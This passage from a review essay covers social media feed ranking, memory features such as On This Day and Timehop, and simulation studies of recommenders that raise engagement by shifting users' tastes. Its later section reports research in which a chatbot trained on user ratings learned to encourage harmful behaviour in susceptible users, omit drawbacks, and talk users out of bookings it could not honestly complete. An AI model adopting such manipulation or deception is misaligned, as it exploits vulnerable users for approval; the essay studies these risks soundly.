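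None of this settles whether the change brought friends closer. A later experiment suggests that the "meaningful social interaction" score was a poor guide to closeness. *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile*, a report from the antitrust trial, describes a test from a 2021 Facebook presentation. The test led people to share more original content, but they spent less time on the app and opened it less often, and their score fell.

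The score may have fallen simply because people who visited less often left fewer comments. If so, it partly measured how much people used Facebook. A company that relied on the score could reject a feature that encouraged people to tell their friends more about their lives.

### Contact between particular friends

None of these experiments measured whether ranking changes contact between particular friends. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether Ana sees Ben's posts and check whether Ana and Ben talk more or less. When Facebook raised or cut the amount of friends' content by 20%, the court considered the effect on time spent in the app. That time could stay the same even if some pairs of friends stopped talking and others talked more.

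The closest thing to such a test is an older Facebook experiment on how links to web pages spread. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012) compared users who could see in their feed that a friend had shared a link with users whose feed Facebook had removed it from, and measured whether they then shared the same link. The researchers also measured how close each user was to the friend, for example by counting the messages and comments the user had received from them.

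People were more likely to share a link that a close friend had shared than one that a distant friend had shared, even when the feed did not show them the friend's post. Close friends often read the same sites and may tell each other about an article in person. Seeing the post in the feed multiplied the chance of sharing by a larger factor when it came from a distant friend.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the chance of sharing a close friend's link is 1% without the feed and 5% with it, while the chance of sharing a distant acquaintance's link is 0.1% without the feed and 1% with it. The feed multiplies the chance by five for the close friend and by ten for the acquaintance, but it adds 4 percentage points for the close friend and only 0.9 for the acquaintance.

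Something similar may be true of personal news. A sister will probably phone about her new job whether or not Facebook shows her post, but a former neighbour's post may be the only way to hear about his. If so, ranking would matter most for distant ties, where users are least likely to notice missing posts. The 2012 experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured whether people passed on links, not whether they contacted the friends who posted them.

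A platform could adapt the design to measure contact. It could choose some of each user's friends at random, show their posts more prominently for several months, and compare how often the user messaged those friends with how often they messaged the rest. It would also need to ask users about calls and visits, and to check whether the promoted friends gained attention at the expense of the others. If they did, the difference between the two groups would overstate the benefit.

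Even this trial would miss ties that weaken because people post less when they get fewer responses. If only a few of Ben's 200 friends stop seeing his posts, he will hardly notice and will keep posting for the others.

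## Interviews and case reports on resurfaced memories and unwanted suggestions

The feed experiments reported averages over thousands of people, which can hide the fact that a feature pleases most users but badly upsets a few. Interviews are a good way to find them and learn what went wrong, but they can't show how common such cases are.

### How Facebook and Apple choose memories

In March 2015, Facebook launched On This Day, which shows users their posts and photographs from the same date in earlier years. Hod (2018), in *All of Your Facebook Memories Are Now in One Place*, put its daily audience at more than 90 million people. By then the company was adding monthly recaps and a list of the friends a user had made on that date.

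Software chooses which memories to show from those that match the date. Facebook's *Engineering for nostalgia* (2016) explains how this worked in the main feed. Filters automatically removed memories that involved former partners or blocked people, and memories the user had already dismissed. Users could also list people and dates to avoid. A model ranked the rest using the user's age, country and past behaviour, the type and age of the post, and what image-recognition software had detected in the picture, such as a cat or a beach. Users saw more memories if they often shared them and fewer if they often dismissed them.

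Apple's Photos app draws on a person's whole library, including pictures they never posted. According to Apple, software on the phone detects faces and upper bodies and groups the pictures by person, typically overnight while the phone charges. It also uses clothing to match someone who is facing away, but only with other pictures from the same occasion. The app also looks for frequent places, past trips and groups of people who appear together, and builds short videos called Memories around them.

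This method depends on how often people appear in photographs, not how much they matter. A father who takes all the family's pictures may hardly be in them. The cover picture also depends partly on what other iPhone users photograph at the same place, according to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*. Users can correct some of this by hand. Apple's *Feature a person, a place, or memory less often in Photos* explains how to see a person less often or never see them in Memories.

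### Facebook's research on On This Day

Facebook's researchers mostly asked which memories people enjoy and share. In *Facebook memories*, Konrad (2017) describes over a dozen studies from two years as a researcher at the company. First, people sorted their memories into themes such as family, food, holidays and achievements. Business Insider's *How Facebook decides which memories to show you* reports that nearly 100 people came to Facebook's lab for this work. Konrad then surveyed a larger group of users who had recently seen a memory, asking them to name its theme and rate how much they had enjoyed it. Finally, Konrad compared the words in memories that people did and didn't share.

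Pictures of family did very well, especially those of children, because people were delighted to see how much the children had grown. Users were more likely to share posts with words like "miss", as in "miss your face", and less likely to share old posts about food. These results helped shape the ranking.

Konrad gives no figures for the survey, so it is hard to tell how large these differences were. The studies measured enjoyment and sharing, but not whether people contacted anyone in the picture. Someone who shares a "miss your face" post may be starting a conversation with an old friend or just adding a nice picture to their page.

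Hod cites research suggesting that this kind of reflection can improve people's mood. In experiments before joining Facebook, Konrad found that recent memories sometimes had this effect. On This Day often brings back much older memories, and people's feelings about those have had more time to change.

Konrad's interviews showed that happy posts can become painful to revisit. A post about the first day of a new job may have dozens of happy comments and still be painful to someone who has since left that job. Psychologists call this a contamination sequence, in which a good memory turns bad because of what happened later. Facebook's filters are poorly suited to catching such cases because everything in the original post looks cheerful.

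Reminders of a relative who has died are harder still to handle, because they can be unwelcome to one person and valued by another. In 2014, Facebook's Year in Review showed Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had just died, with the line "Here's what your year looked like!" But Kimberly Czubek, whose husband had died suddenly, told Business Insider that Facebook's On This Day made her cry every time and also comforted her. She came to appreciate the regular reminders of him, which she would otherwise have had to dig for. A filter that removed everyone who had died would have helped Meyer but taken those reminders away from Czubek.

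### Anniversaries, streaks and likes

*When is the right time to remember?* (Jacobsen, 2022) draws on interviews with 26 users of Timehop, an app that gathers old posts and photographs from several services and shows them on their anniversaries. Jacobsen also held four focus groups about similar features from Facebook, Apple and Google, with participants aged from 18 to their late 70s.

Several Timehop users said that the anniversary made a memory feel more significant. One, Sarah, found it "more momentous to remember it at that exact moment". Another liked the thought that the weather outside would be much the same. An engineer who had worked on Timehop told Jacobsen that the team had tried other intervals, such as six months, but too much was different for users to place themselves in the earlier time. After exactly a year, the season and much of daily life are the same, and any changes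 stand out.

Mary, a participant in one of the focus groups, preferred recaps of the previous month to a four-year-old post with "somebody who I don't talk to anymore". She found the older post less relevant to her life now, though a reminder like that might revive a friendship.

Timehop keeps streaks, as Snapchat does, but for looking at memories every day. One user, Diana, said that when a painful memory came up, she tapped through it as fast as she could because she wanted to keep her streak but did not want to deal with the memory that day. The app would still count that as a day of use.

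People in the focus groups also worried about likes. William said that if a post about an awesome day got only three likes, he might come to associate the day with that number. Eva thought a party photograph with no likes could tarnish the memory of the party, but that nobody would care about a silly picture of two friends. Jane avoided posting memories she cherished because she knew she would end up caring about the number of likes. If many people hold back the memories they cherish, their friends will see less of what matters most to them.

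These participants described a change in how they valued a memory, not in what they could recall. They were also partly speculating about what might happen, and sometimes answering leading questions. When the interviewer asked Jane whether caring about likes would change how she remembered an event, she said it "might somewhat". The interviews with Timehop users probably miss people who tried the app and gave it up, because Jacobsen found participants by searching Twitter for people who mentioned it, and most of them used it routinely.

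Experimental evidence on likes and recall is limited. In one study, psychologists gave 58 students photographs with short descriptions, had them post some of these on Instagram, and tested their memory the next day. The number of likes a student received was not significantly related to how many details they remembered. But these were stock photographs of other people's lives, so the result is weak evidence on whether a poor response could spoil someone's memory of their own party.

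### Former partners

For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 American adults who had come across upsetting content about a former partner on Facebook. Ten had seen painful memories in On This Day, six had seen upsetting news in their feeds, and eleven had encountered the former partner in shared spaces, such as the comments under a mutual friend's photo.

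On This Day reminded one man going through a difficult divorce that his wife had once called him the best husband ever. During the interview he learned that he could block her from his memories, but he wasn't sure he wanted to. They had been together for 13 years, and he wondered what else he would lose. Better filters would not solve this for him, because he had not decided what he wanted to see.

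Other people took steps to avoid reminders of an ex but saw them anyway. One man tried to delete everything about a past relationship from his timeline, but On This Day showed him posts he had missed. Business Insider describes someone who had blocked an ex from On This Day and still saw a picture of him because nobody had tagged him in it. Face recognition like Apple's could identify an untagged person, but a young adult in another set of interviews called it "completely terrifying" that an iPhone could recognise people by their faces.

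Pinter and colleagues write that Facebook might suggest an ex's new partner as a friend. Something close to this happened to one woman around the time of her divorce, when "People You May Know" suggested relatives of her husband's girlfriend and of the girlfriend's wife at the time. She had already blocked her husband, his family and their mutual friends, and she found it bizarre that Facebook suggested people she had no friends in common with.

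Facebook now also draws on shared groups and uploaded contact details, so removing every mutual friend may not remove every connection it can use between two people. The woman had blocked people partly for her own safety and to protect her daughter. If Facebook also suggested her to those relatives, she would have had no way of knowing. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, being suggested to him could be much more serious than seeing his name.

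Some participants strained other relationships while trying to avoid their exes. One woman deleted or hid her own photos of a former boyfriend, but her family's pages still had some. When she removed her name from those photos, her relatives were annoyed and asked why she was mad at them. Another participant asked her family to stop liking her ex-husband's photos.

Only four of the 19 participants had used Facebook's tools for unfriending or blocking, and seven were still Facebook friends with their exes. One woman said that unfriending felt permanent, as if it ruled out being friends later. A remaining link therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants to see more of a person. But several participants kept the link because the relationship still mattered to them, so assuming that they want to see nothing would also be a mistake.

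Pinter and colleagues recruited people who had been upset, so their study can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Even if only one in 1,000 of On This Day's 90 million daily users saw something painful, that would be 90,000 people a day, yet they would barely change the average in a survey of enjoyment. Participants also had to guess why Facebook had shown them something, and many blamed themselves or their relatives as well as the company.

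### Friends who are missing from the feed

A feed can also affect a friendship by leaving someone out. Pinter and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues, in which Facebook users were surprised and angry to learn that the feed was not showing some of their friends' posts. Some had thought that a friend missing from their feed was being cold to them.

If Ana stops seeing Ben's posts and concludes that he has lost interest in her, she may write to him less, and he may then reasonably conclude the same about her. None of the feed experiments tested for this. The mistake should be fairly easy to correct, because Ana only has to learn that Ben kept posting. But people who have never heard of feed ranking have no reason to suspect that their feed is leaving posts out.

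### Whether reviewing some memories weakens others

A platform that brings back only some photographs might also change what people remember. In Scientific American's *How Facebook Learns While You Forget*, the memory researcher Julia Shaw argues that when Facebook reminds people of one moment from a holiday, they are likely to forget related details that the reminder leaves out, such as what the hotel pool looked like.

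Her argument rests on retrieval-induced forgetting, a well-established laboratory effect. In the original experiment, people studied pairs of words such as "fruit–orange" and then practised recalling half of the fruits. Later they remembered the practised fruits better, and the other fruits worse, than words from categories they had not practised.

Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, tested whether this also happens when people review photographs of a real day. They took students around a university campus and pointed out and commented on six objects at each of eight places. Forty of the students then saw photographs of half the objects from half the places, and tried to name each object and recall the comment. About 15 minutes later, they listed every object they could remember from each place.

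In a second experiment, another 40 students took their own photographs in the morning to fit categories such as "something orange". In the afternoon they reviewed some of the photographs three times and then took the test.

| Objects | Campus tour, same day | Campus tour, a week later | Own photographs, same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Not reviewed, but from a reviewed place or category | 53% | 40% | 51% |
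| From a place or category with no review | 60% | 44% | 66% |

Reviewing some objects made students forget related ones, by about 7 percentage points after the tour and 15 for their own photographs. But it improved their memory of the reviewed objects by at least as much. After the tour, students remembered 66% of all the objects from a place where they had reviewed half of them, compared with 60% from a place where they had reviewed none. For their own photographs, the gain and the loss cancelled out, and students remembered about 66% with or without review.

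A week after the tour, the students still remembered the reviewed objects much better. The loss for related objects had shrunk to about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect may not always fade, since other experiments have found forgetting that lasts for several days. Still, this result makes it doubtful that a single reminder would permanently erase someone's other memories of a holiday.

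A bigger difficulty in applying this to Facebook or Apple is that the students had to make an effort to recall something that was not in the picture. Cinel and colleagues cite evidence that just seeing an item again does not cause people to forget related items. Glancing at a beach photograph and scrolling on may therefore cause no forgetting, while spending five minutes telling a friend about that afternoon might. Diana, who taps through Timehop to save her streak, is probably at little risk.

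Real memories are also more closely connected to one another than the objects in a list are. A picture of the hotel may remind someone of the pool, and then of the friend who fell in. In laboratory studies, strong connections like these tend to reduce retrieval-induced forgetting.

*Repeated Retrieval of Generalized Memories can Impair Specific Autobiographical Recall* reports three experiments in which repeatedly recalling a general memory made it harder for students to remember related specific events. Someone who keeps thinking "we always had fun at the lake" may find it harder to recall a particular afternoon there. An app's themed videos could conceivably encourage this kind of forgetting, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

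Experiments on real platforms have mostly studied posting, and their results conflict. In the Instagram experiment, students later recognised 90% of the photographs they had posted and 63% of those they had not, and posting did not make them forget related photographs. Vasquez and Stone (2020) reported in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting for Details Associated with Posted and Unposted Information on Facebook* that posting did make people forget related details. This study deserves less weight because it was a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures. The results may conflict because people sometimes post a picture without really thinking about the event.

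A diary-style case study with Timehop, which brought back six years of posts and photographs, comes closest to studying a memory feature in ordinary use. Photographs prompted more remembering than text did, and the memories had little influence on mood, thinking or behaviour afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether Timehop changed what was remembered.

No published experiment shows that a memory feature on a real platform changes what its users remember. The features probably have some effect, because being reminded of an event usually helps people remember it. It is much less certain that they also weaken other memories.

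A platform could test both by turning the feature off for a random group of users for a year. It could then ask all users to describe a past holiday or birthday before showing them any pictures of it. It would mainly compare how much each group remembered about the moments and friends that the feature had not brought back. It could also ask whether users had recently written to anyone who was there, since someone might remember a college roommate more vividly after a year of old photographs and still not have contacted him.

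## Models of recommenders that gain by changing their users

If a feed changes what its users enjoy, some of those changes will make them easier to please. A recommender trained to raise engagement over many sessions may therefore get more of it by changing users' preferences than by catering to the ones they already have, even if its designers never thought of this. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in simulations, because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly.

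### A ten-session example

Suppose a user gets a value of 0.6 from a session of friends' posts and 0.5 from a session of strangers' videos, and the platform measures this value as engagement. After five sessions of videos, the user's tastes have changed so that videos give 0.9 and friends' posts 0.2. Over ten sessions, the platform gets 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 in engagement if it always shows friends' posts and 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 = 7.0 if it always shows videos.

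A system that looks one session ahead shows friends' posts, which yield 0.6, instead of videos, which yield 0.5. It faces the same choice in every session, so it never starts the change. A system that counts all ten sessions shows videos, giving up 0.1 in each of the first five sessions and gaining 0.3 in each of the last five. Counting seven sessions is enough to give videos the higher total, 4.3 against 4.2 for friends' posts.

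Many systems give later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor *γ* for each session of delay. Here every loss of 0.1 comes five sessions before a gain of 0.3, so over ten sessions videos give the higher discounted total if 0.3*γ*⁵ is greater than 0.1, which requires a *γ* above about 0.80.

A recommender can learn to change its users without any designer planning it, and without having any concept of a preference. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different choices, records the rewards that follow, and more often makes the choices that led to higher rewards. If it happens to show some users a sequence of videos and their engagement later rises, training makes it more likely to show that sequence again.

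The user might not agree that the videos were better. By the user's original tastes, ten sessions of videos were worth 5.0 and ten sessions of friends' posts were worth 6.0.

Some platforms already reward recommenders for what users do later. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Pinterest that credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session. They looked for behaviour that predicted which occasional users would become regular ones, and in live tests the new rewards improved engagement and retention. This credit stops when the session ends, so the horizon is still fairly short, and they did not measure whether users' tastes changed.

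The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already change people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable, and that this pushes people towards political extremes. When the forum user zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, another contributor suggested a simpler explanation. People click on extreme posts, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show those posts, and viewers may become more extreme as a side effect.

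The two explanations predict different behavior. Only a system that gains from changing its users would show someone posts that get fewer clicks today because they lead to more clicks next month.

### How a hidden incentive comes to light

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning program will find such an opportunity. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as its users' interests. They call the incentive to cause a shift hidden if the shift would improve the program's performance but the program behaves as though it would not. Training a recommender on the next click alone should hide the incentive, because the recommender gets no credit for later clicks.

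They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program trained only on its score in the current round should defect.

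Simple learners did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations the learners often came to cooperate, although each was still trained only on the current round. Learners that had been cooperating were collecting the extra point when they were compared, so they were less likely to be replaced.

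Making a program short-sighted is therefore harder than it sounds. Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of what each choice earns, failed the same test in three of five runs even without such selection. A program that mostly repeats its last move records many high scores for cooperating, because it usually cooperated in the previous round too.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in similar articles, and they used the service more when the top article interested them more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

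Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that the training method increased it. As a remedy, they tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices. This worked well in the game but not in the news recommender.

Companies select in a similar way when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the most engagement. In the ten-session example, a version that always shows videos would lose a five-session test 2.5 to 3.0 and win a ten-session test 7.0 to 6.0. A company that ran the longer test would choose the version that changes its users, even if no version plans ahead.

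### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this behaviour precisely. They compare a recommender with the same recommender trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want. If the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation, the real recommender is exploiting user tampering. The long-horizon system in the ten-session example does so, because it would show friends' posts if the user's tastes were fixed.

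They then simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the other side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

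The recommender used Q-learning, this time with credit for later clicks, and learned a three-phase strategy. It first showed left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

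The middle phase distinguishes this strategy from simply showing people what they click on. Each right-wing article the recommender shows the strong-left user loses it 0.3 expected clicks, so seven of them lose about 2.1. The recommender can recover these over the last 15 recommendations if the chance of a click on a left-wing article rises from 40% to 54%, which is possible in the simulation.

The gain from tampering was small. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then kept to whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a much safer one was nearly as good. The result is also somewhat encouraging, since a company might lose little by ruling out the polarising strategy.

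The result depends on the assumption that articles from the other side make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on research with social media users, but acknowledge that they have greatly simplified it. If such articles made people more moderate instead, the middle phase would lose clicks both during that phase and later.

One possible remedy is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the system according to those, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. But if the user later became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system, it would still show them very little political content. A better standard would have to allow for the ways people's tastes would change without the system's influence.

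### Predicting preference shifts before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a standard and a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users before anyone uses it.

They describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and an item as another list, *x*ₜ. The item's value to the user is *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the ten-session example, the user starts at (0.6, 0.5) and a video is (0, 1), so its value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

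A platform cannot observe *u*ₜ, but it has records of what it showed people and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from these records. They assume that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to *e*^(*βv*), where *v* is the item's value and *β* measures how consistently people choose what they value most. If two items have values of 0.6 and 0.5, people choose the better one 52% of the time when *β* is 1 and 60% of the time when it is 4. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences, put through this rule, predict the choices people made.

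The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used. The network estimates the user's next preferences, the new recommender picks a list of items, and the choice rule selects one of them. They add this simulated choice to the user's history and repeat the process. Running the simulation many times gives a range of preferences the user might end up with.

Carroll and colleagues judge the predicted changes by how far they depart from two that they consider fairly safe. The first is no change at all. The second, which they call a natural preference shift, is ideally how people would change if they could see everything available and had full control over what they become. Since nobody has data on such people, the researchers instead use the change that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random.

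If *s*ₜ stands for the safe preferences, the distance from them is the expected value of

*D* = Σₜ (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *s*ₜ · *x*ₜ)

This distance is the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, minus their value under the safe preferences the user would otherwise have had. If we treat the initial preferences as safe, always showing videos in the ten-session example gives a distance of 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0, while always showing friends' posts gives zero.

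With the penalty, the recommender is rewarded for three equally weighted scores instead of one. They measure the value of the chosen items by the user's current, initial, and natural preferences. If the user in the example would not have changed naturally, videos score 7.0 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 17.0 and friends' posts score 18.0, so the recommender no longer gains by changing the user.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, who gradually adjusted their tastes to what they expected the feed to offer. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. After training on 7,500 simulated histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method given an exact model of how the users changed.

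The researchers then compared four recommenders, which they first trained directly on the simulated users.

| Value of chosen items by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
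| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that had no value by the users' initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

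A real platform would have to train on the network's estimates instead of true preferences. When the researchers did this, the recommender with the penalty still had a much higher sum than the one without it, 15.52 against 3.36. But the network estimated the sum for the recommender without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a platform that used them to decide whether a single recommender was acceptable might approve a bad one.

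### Good changes and the random baseline

The most serious objection to this method is that it also penalises changes for the better. Suppose the sessions worth 0.5 were posts from a local choir instead of videos. A newcomer to town finds them a little dull at first, but after five sessions loves them and starts going to rehearsals. The numbers are the same as before, so the penalty would keep the choir's posts out of the feed.

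Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. They regard a large distance from the listed changes as a reason to investigate, which is sensible if someone does investigate. The incomplete list is a bigger problem when the penalty is part of training, because the recommender then avoids the penalised change and nobody finds out what it would have been.

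The random baseline is also not neutral. On a platform where most posts come from strangers, a random feed would rarely show a user their friends' posts. After a few months, the user might care less about those friends, and the method would treat this loss of interest as natural. A baseline for a social platform might instead be a feed of all friends' posts in chronological order, although that would favour friends who post a lot.

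### Why short-sighted systems also change people

A recommender can change people's tastes without gaining from the change. Suppose the user in the ten-session example had started with 0.6 for videos and 0.5 for friends' posts. A system that looks one session ahead would show videos immediately, because they are worth more in that session. If five sessions of videos have the same effect as before, the user again ends up with 0.9 for videos and 0.2 for friends' posts.

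This happened in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, where the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but not as far. The items users chose under the short-sighted recommender were worth 1.99 by their initial preferences, compared with 6.21 under the long-horizon recommender with the penalty.

A short horizon removes only the incentive to show people things they currently like less in order to change their preferences. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They favour the first because they don't want a system to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

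### Evidence from real platforms

These effects are much harder to find in real data. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes mixed evidence on whether recommenders trap people in an ever narrower range of content.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs that Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes. The study used book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) introduced this measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* and tried it out on film ratings.

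For each period, Rystrøm multiplied a user's rating of each book by how well the book fitted a category, such as thrillers, and added up the results. A user counted as having changed preferences if this total went from more than two standard deviations above the user's recent average to more than two below it. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between. If a reader's total for thrillers peaks, then runs 6, 4 and 5 before dropping below the lower limit, the barrier is 15.

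The average barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years, after adjusting for how many books people rated. The estimate covers only about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million people in the data, because most had rated too few books or had not changed preferences by this definition. The second exclusion is a serious weakness, because it would leave out anyone whom a recommender had kept reading thrillers for good.

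The data also include no recommendations, so Rystrøm could not compare readers who followed Amazon's suggestions with readers who ignored them. Readers may take longer to leave a genre simply because more books in it are on sale. Rystrøm rightly concludes that the study found no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Rystrøm also summarises a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues that compared people who followed recommendations on the non-commercial film site MovieLens with people who didn't. The films people saw became slightly less varied over time, but the drop was smaller for those who followed the recommendations. This is some evidence against the idea that recommenders narrow people's tastes, though people who follow recommendations may be more adventurous to begin with.

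Randomised evidence is more convincing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment with a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the platform's recommender learned from this behaviour, and people remained more engaged after the campaign ended. It is not clear that their tastes changed, because the campaign may have helped the recommender discover interests they already had. The researchers suggest that platforms could use campaigns to discover such interests.

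zdgroff proposed a test that would separate these possibilities better. Researchers would give a recommender to one random group and not to another, then put both groups in the same environment and check whether the first had become more predictable. The experiment on X came fairly close to this, since the algorithmic feed changed which accounts people followed, but it did not test whether X gained anything by the change.

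To test whether a feed learns to increase engagement by changing its users, a platform could train one version on the next click and another on engagement over several months, and assign users to them at random. If people clicked less at first and more later on the posts the second version showed them, as in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, this would be good evidence that it had learned to do so.

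### Chat models trained on users' approval

Chatbots have a similar incentive if their developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models, usually Llama 3 8B itself, also played the users. The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well.

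In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to give such replies. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users approved of this encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% suitable advice.

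A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of most users, so training favours identifying those who would approve. The chatbot could identify them from background details, such as a sign that someone depended heavily on it. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem, because the chatbot behaved normally with nearly everyone.

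In another set of conversations, closer to the ten-session example, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. The chatbot gained higher ratings by changing what people did, although the researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

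These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not behave noticeably worse. A short horizon therefore gives little protection when a user can immediately reward a harmful reply.

The remedies tested were not very reliable. Adding safety examples improved scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But when a ticket-booking chatbot could no longer learn to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking.

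The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. It is better evidence of what training does to a chatbot when some users do reward them. The chatbot learned the tactics without anyone programming them, and despite its safety training.

### What simulations leave open

A simulation can show that a cause is enough to produce an effect. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a city. The recommender models similarly show that a reward for long-run engagement can be enough to make a system change its users, if the users' tastes respond in the right way. They cannot show how often this happens on Facebook or how large the effect is.

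Small decisions can also reverse a simulation's result. Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier study of whether recommenders make people's behaviour more alike. The study measured this by pairing each user with the most similar other user, based on the recommender's estimates of their tastes. Winecoff and colleagues at first used true tastes instead, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. In the original study, every recommender made people more alike than an ideal one would, but when users were paired by true tastes, some recommenders made them less alike.

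The simulated users are the weakest part of these models. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) warns that building realistic ones is at least as hard as building a good recommender. The strength of the incentive on a real platform depends on how quickly people's tastes change, whether those tastes change back, and whether a program could detect the effect among everything else that affects clicks. zdgroff suspects that for the algorithms of 2021, any gain from making people more predictable would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like.

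Real people may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting. If the user in the ten-session example got tired of videos after three sessions and stopped watching them, the system would have given up 0.3 with no later gain.

The same caution applies to remedies. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) notes that a system that succeeds in simulation may not do well in real use. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues designed worked on simulated users whose behaviour the researchers had specified. On a real platform, it might prevent much less change in users or reduce engagement much more.

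The recommender simulations by Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their colleagues do not include friends who react to what the platform does. If a feed shows Ana videos instead of Ben's posts, Ben gets fewer replies and may post less, so after several sessions the feed may have little from him to show. Ana would then watch more videos even if she still preferred to hear from Ben, and a model trained on her choices could easily infer, wrongly, that her preferences had changed.

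## When influence counts as manipulation

A feed that shows people videos until they lose interest in their friends sounds manipulative, at least if its operator benefits from this. Some people would say the same of a birthday reminder meant mainly to get them to open an app. But it is hard to say what about the way an influence works makes it wrong, and philosophers disagree even about ordinary features.

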